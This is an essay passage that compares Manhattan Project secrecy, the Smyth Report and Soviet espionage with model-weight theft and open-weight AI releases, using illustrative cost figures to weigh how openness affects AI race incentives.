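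Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said it would take twenty. The Soviet test came just under five years after the memorandum, so Bush and Conant were much closer. Spying, which they did not know about, may have helped make their forecast look good. But if Holloway is right that spying saved two or three years, the Soviet Union would still have had the bomb in about eight years without it.

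William Shurcliff, a physicist who advised Bush, made the best case for secrecy in a memo of December 1944. He accepted that secrets eventually leak but argued that a delay of years or decades was worthwhile, above all against small countries that could not develop the bomb alone. He also knew that the fragments spies collect could be worth little. His job included distributing captured information about German weapons, and he recalled that the Allies had serious gaps in their knowledge of the V-1 flying bomb until one was captured reasonably intact. He was too optimistic about security at Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, but his point about fragments was sound. An open-weight release gives everyone the whole model to study, much as the captured V-1 gave the Allies a nearly complete weapon to examine.

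Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt. The idea of an agreement survived the war, and in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, Patterson told President Harry Truman in 1945 that he fully supported Stimson's plan to approach Russia. As negotiations approached, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. According to the Department of Energy, Bush and Groves assumed that production of bomb material would continue at first and that inspectors could later verify that nobody was diverting it to weapons. No such inspection system was set up before the Soviet test. The United States kept its monopoly and the race came, so this history can't show whether sharing with inspection would have prevented it.

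### The Smyth Report as a partial release

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released an official report on the project, which the physicist Henry Smyth had written at Groves's request. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret laboratories and production sites and explained fission and the chain reaction. It left out much of what an engineer would need to build a bomb.

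Smyth's stated reason for publishing, in a preface that the Department of Energy quotes, was that citizens bore the final responsibility for national policy and could carry it out wisely only if they were informed. Officials also favored publication because they thought the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway, and because an official account would show thousands of former employees what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

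Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new recruits. They then filled some of its gaps with material from spies. The report and the spying complemented each other, and R1's published recipe might similarly make stolen refinements more useful.

The dates limit what this proves, because spies had sent much of their best material before the report came out in August 1945, so it cannot have prompted them to collect that material. But publishing the general principles evidently did not satisfy the Soviet Union, since Klaus Fuchs, the other leading spy in the project, kept meeting his Soviet contact until early 1949, by then working at a British nuclear laboratory.

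In most open-weight releases, developers publish the finished model but disclose little about how they made it. This is almost the reverse of what Smyth did, so the Smyth Report is a better guide to what happens when a laboratory publishes its methods than to the effects of releasing a model like Kimi K3.

### Why a lead that others can take may be worth less

Bush feared that secrecy would spur Russia on. *Hot Take*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly argues that securing AI laboratories could make things worse. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as its developer had trained it, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by training one, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first developer to reach a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so developers would have an enormous incentive to race. Better security,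 the post argues, moves the world towards the second extreme.

A state also has less to fear from coming second if it expects to steal or download its rival's model within weeks. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a leader whose rival would need 12 months to catch up on its own. Where theft is possible, it has an even chance of success, and a successful theft cuts the lead to two months.

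| Situation | Lead without theft | Lead after theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft impossible, no free equal | 12 months | – | 12 months |
| Theft possible, no free equal | 12 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| Theft possible, free equal after 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Theft impossible, free equal after 4 months | 4 months | – | 4 months |

Suppose each month of lead is worth $10 million and the extra effort needed to finish first costs $50 million. A secure lead is worth $120 million and one exposed to theft is worth $70 million, so either justifies the effort. If an equally capable free model is on the way, the lead is worth only $30 million, and the leader does better to slow down.

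The leader also has less reason to guard its model when an equally capable one is freely available. Perfect security would then add only one month to the expected lead, worth $10 million, whereas without the free model it would lengthen the lead from seven months to twelve, a gain worth $50 million. A strong open release by one developer could therefore lead closed laboratories to spend less on protecting the models it matches, even if those laboratories are not usually open.

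The rival's motive to spy falls by the same proportion. As in the earlier calculation of a thief's gain, a successful theft brings it the model ten months early in the first case and two months early in the second. If theft succeeds half the time, the rival can expect to gain five months or one, so a $20 million operation is worthwhile only without the free release of an equal model. With that release, even if the leader relaxes its security so far that theft succeeds nine times in ten, the rival gains only 1.8 months on average, worth $18 million, which is still less than the operation costs.

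*Hot Take* notes a problem with the argument. It predicts that nobody would invest much in very powerful AI while security is as weak as it is, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors may think theft is less likely than *Hot Take* suggests, or expect to earn their money back before it happens. A thief who cannot openly sell a stolen model also takes few of its developer's customers. The possibility of theft has not discouraged investment nearly as much as the simplest version of the argument implies.

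Theft has another weakness as a way to calm a race: the leader may not know about it. In the spring of 1945, Groves was still predicting a twenty-year Soviet delay, although spies had already begun sending his project's secrets to Moscow. He greatly overestimated the American lead because he did not know how much they had passed on. An open release is public, so a leader can take it into account when deciding how hard to race. If fewer secrets do reduce racing, open release should do it more reliably than espionage.

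### Why a shorter lead may be more dangerous

Openness may discourage racing by reducing the prize for winning, but it can also shrink the leader's lead and leave less time for caution. In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific insights. He concluded that the final stages of a race to superintelligent AI would probably become more closely competitive, because developers would differ mainly in computing power and data.

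In his example, the work needed to keep a new system under control takes six months after the rest of it is ready. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. With more teams near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable raise the same problem, since a developer with a narrow lead could fall behind by adopting them.

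The averages in the table make this look less serious than it is. With a secure 12-month lead, the leader can pause for six months and still be six months ahead. If theft is possible, the lead is equally likely to be 12 months or two. A six-month pause is then safe only half the time, even though the expected lead is seven months, and the leader may not know which lead it has. If a free model of equal capability is available after four months, the leader always loses its lead by pausing for six.

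Bostrom uses "openness" to mean much more than publishing weights, so his argument applies more directly to R1's published method than to an ordinary open-weight release. One advantage he considered is that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was plausibly good on balance. He argued that a general rule requiring openness might reduce investment in research, because firms would earn less from their own ideas, but that a single developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress. What Moonshot and DeepSeek have done is closer to the second case, which gives less support to the idea that openness slows a race.

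Rivals may also try harder when they are close. Suppose winning brings a 12-month lead worth $120 million, and spending an extra $10 million would raise a distant rival's chance of winning by only five percentage points. The expected gain is $6 million, less than the outlay, so the rival doesn't spend the money. Now suppose open releases shrink the prize to $30 million but bring the rival close enough that the same spending would raise its chance by 40 points. The expected gain is then $12 million, so the rival spends the money. Whether openness calms a race depends on whether it reduces the value of winning by a larger factor than it increases the effect of extra spending.

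Formal models of AI races do not settle whether fewer secrets mean less racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found the danger greatest when rivals are hostile, know about each other's projects and are closely matched. Espionage tends to produce all three conditions. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a wider gap can instead increase the danger. A hostile competitor that is far behind may see reckless shortcuts as its only chance, whereas one that is nearly level could win without them.

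In both models, hostility increases the danger. This gives open release an advantage over theft, because a rival that downloads a published model has wronged nobody. Governments expect some spying and may overlook a minor case, but discovering an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post can do lasting damage to relations. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons less likely. Open release does not guarantee good relations, though, as the American accusations about how Moonshot built K3 show.

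### Where the comparison fails

Andreessen is right that AI differs from the atomic bomb in being mathematics, but he draws the wrong lesson from the difference. Bomb designs were information too, and spies copied them. But spies could not steal useful amounts of uranium and plutonium, whose production took up most of the Manhattan Project's effort. One Soviet spy delivered 162 micrograms of enriched uranium, which was enough to analyse but far too little for a bomb.

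Model weights have no counterpart in this history because they are a finished product that a thief can copy almost for free. The nearest equivalent would be a bomb that a spy could duplicate by photographing it. A thief would still need processors to run the weights, but the Soviet experience probably understates how much time stealing them could save. It is a better guide to algorithmic secrets, which a thief must understand, test and combine with scarce hardware.

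Small differences in quality also matter more in AI than in bombs. Shurcliff pointed out that keeping ahead in bombs might prove futile, because an enemy could destroy a country's main cities with obsolete ones. But a rival with an old AI model is at a disadvantage if the latest model finds flaws that the old one misses. Each new frontier model therefore gives thieves a new target, whereas the basic bomb design was hardly worth stealing again once several countries had bombs.

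The two cases also differ in who shares. Bush and Conant wanted the leading country to share what it knew so that its rivals would have less to fear, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from developers behind the frontier. Moonshot's release of K3, for example, does not show the Chinese government what OpenAI or Anthropic has in its laboratory.

### Spying to find out how far a rival has got

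This leaves a motive for spying other than copying a rival's model. Bush worried about a secret race, in which each side prepares for the worst because it cannot see what the other is doing. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. Knowing that the weapon existed and how close it was to completion would have been useful to him even if he could never have copied the design.

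Suppose a government thinks a rival's unreleased model is equally likely to be two months or ten months ahead of its own. A crash programme would cost $40 million and avert a loss of $100 million, but only if the gap is ten months. Without more information, the government runs the programme, because $40 million is less than the expected loss of $50 million. If a spy could tell it the true gap, it could skip the programme half the time, reducing the average cost to $20 million. The spy's report is therefore worth $20 million, even though it contains no weights or methods. Releasing K3 reduces that value only if the release reveals the size of the gap.

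In this example, spying also makes the race less intense, because half the time the government learns that it can relax. The other half of the time it learns that it is far behind, and the Armstrong model gives reason to worry about rivals who know they are close. Spying can therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on what the spy finds.

A laboratory could weaken this motive by announcing how capable its unreleased models are, but a rival could not tell whether the announcement was true or complete. Bush and Conant's inspectors would have dealt with that problem by checking in person. Open-weight developers let outsiders examine finished models, which is much easier to agree to than letting a competitor's government see models still in training.
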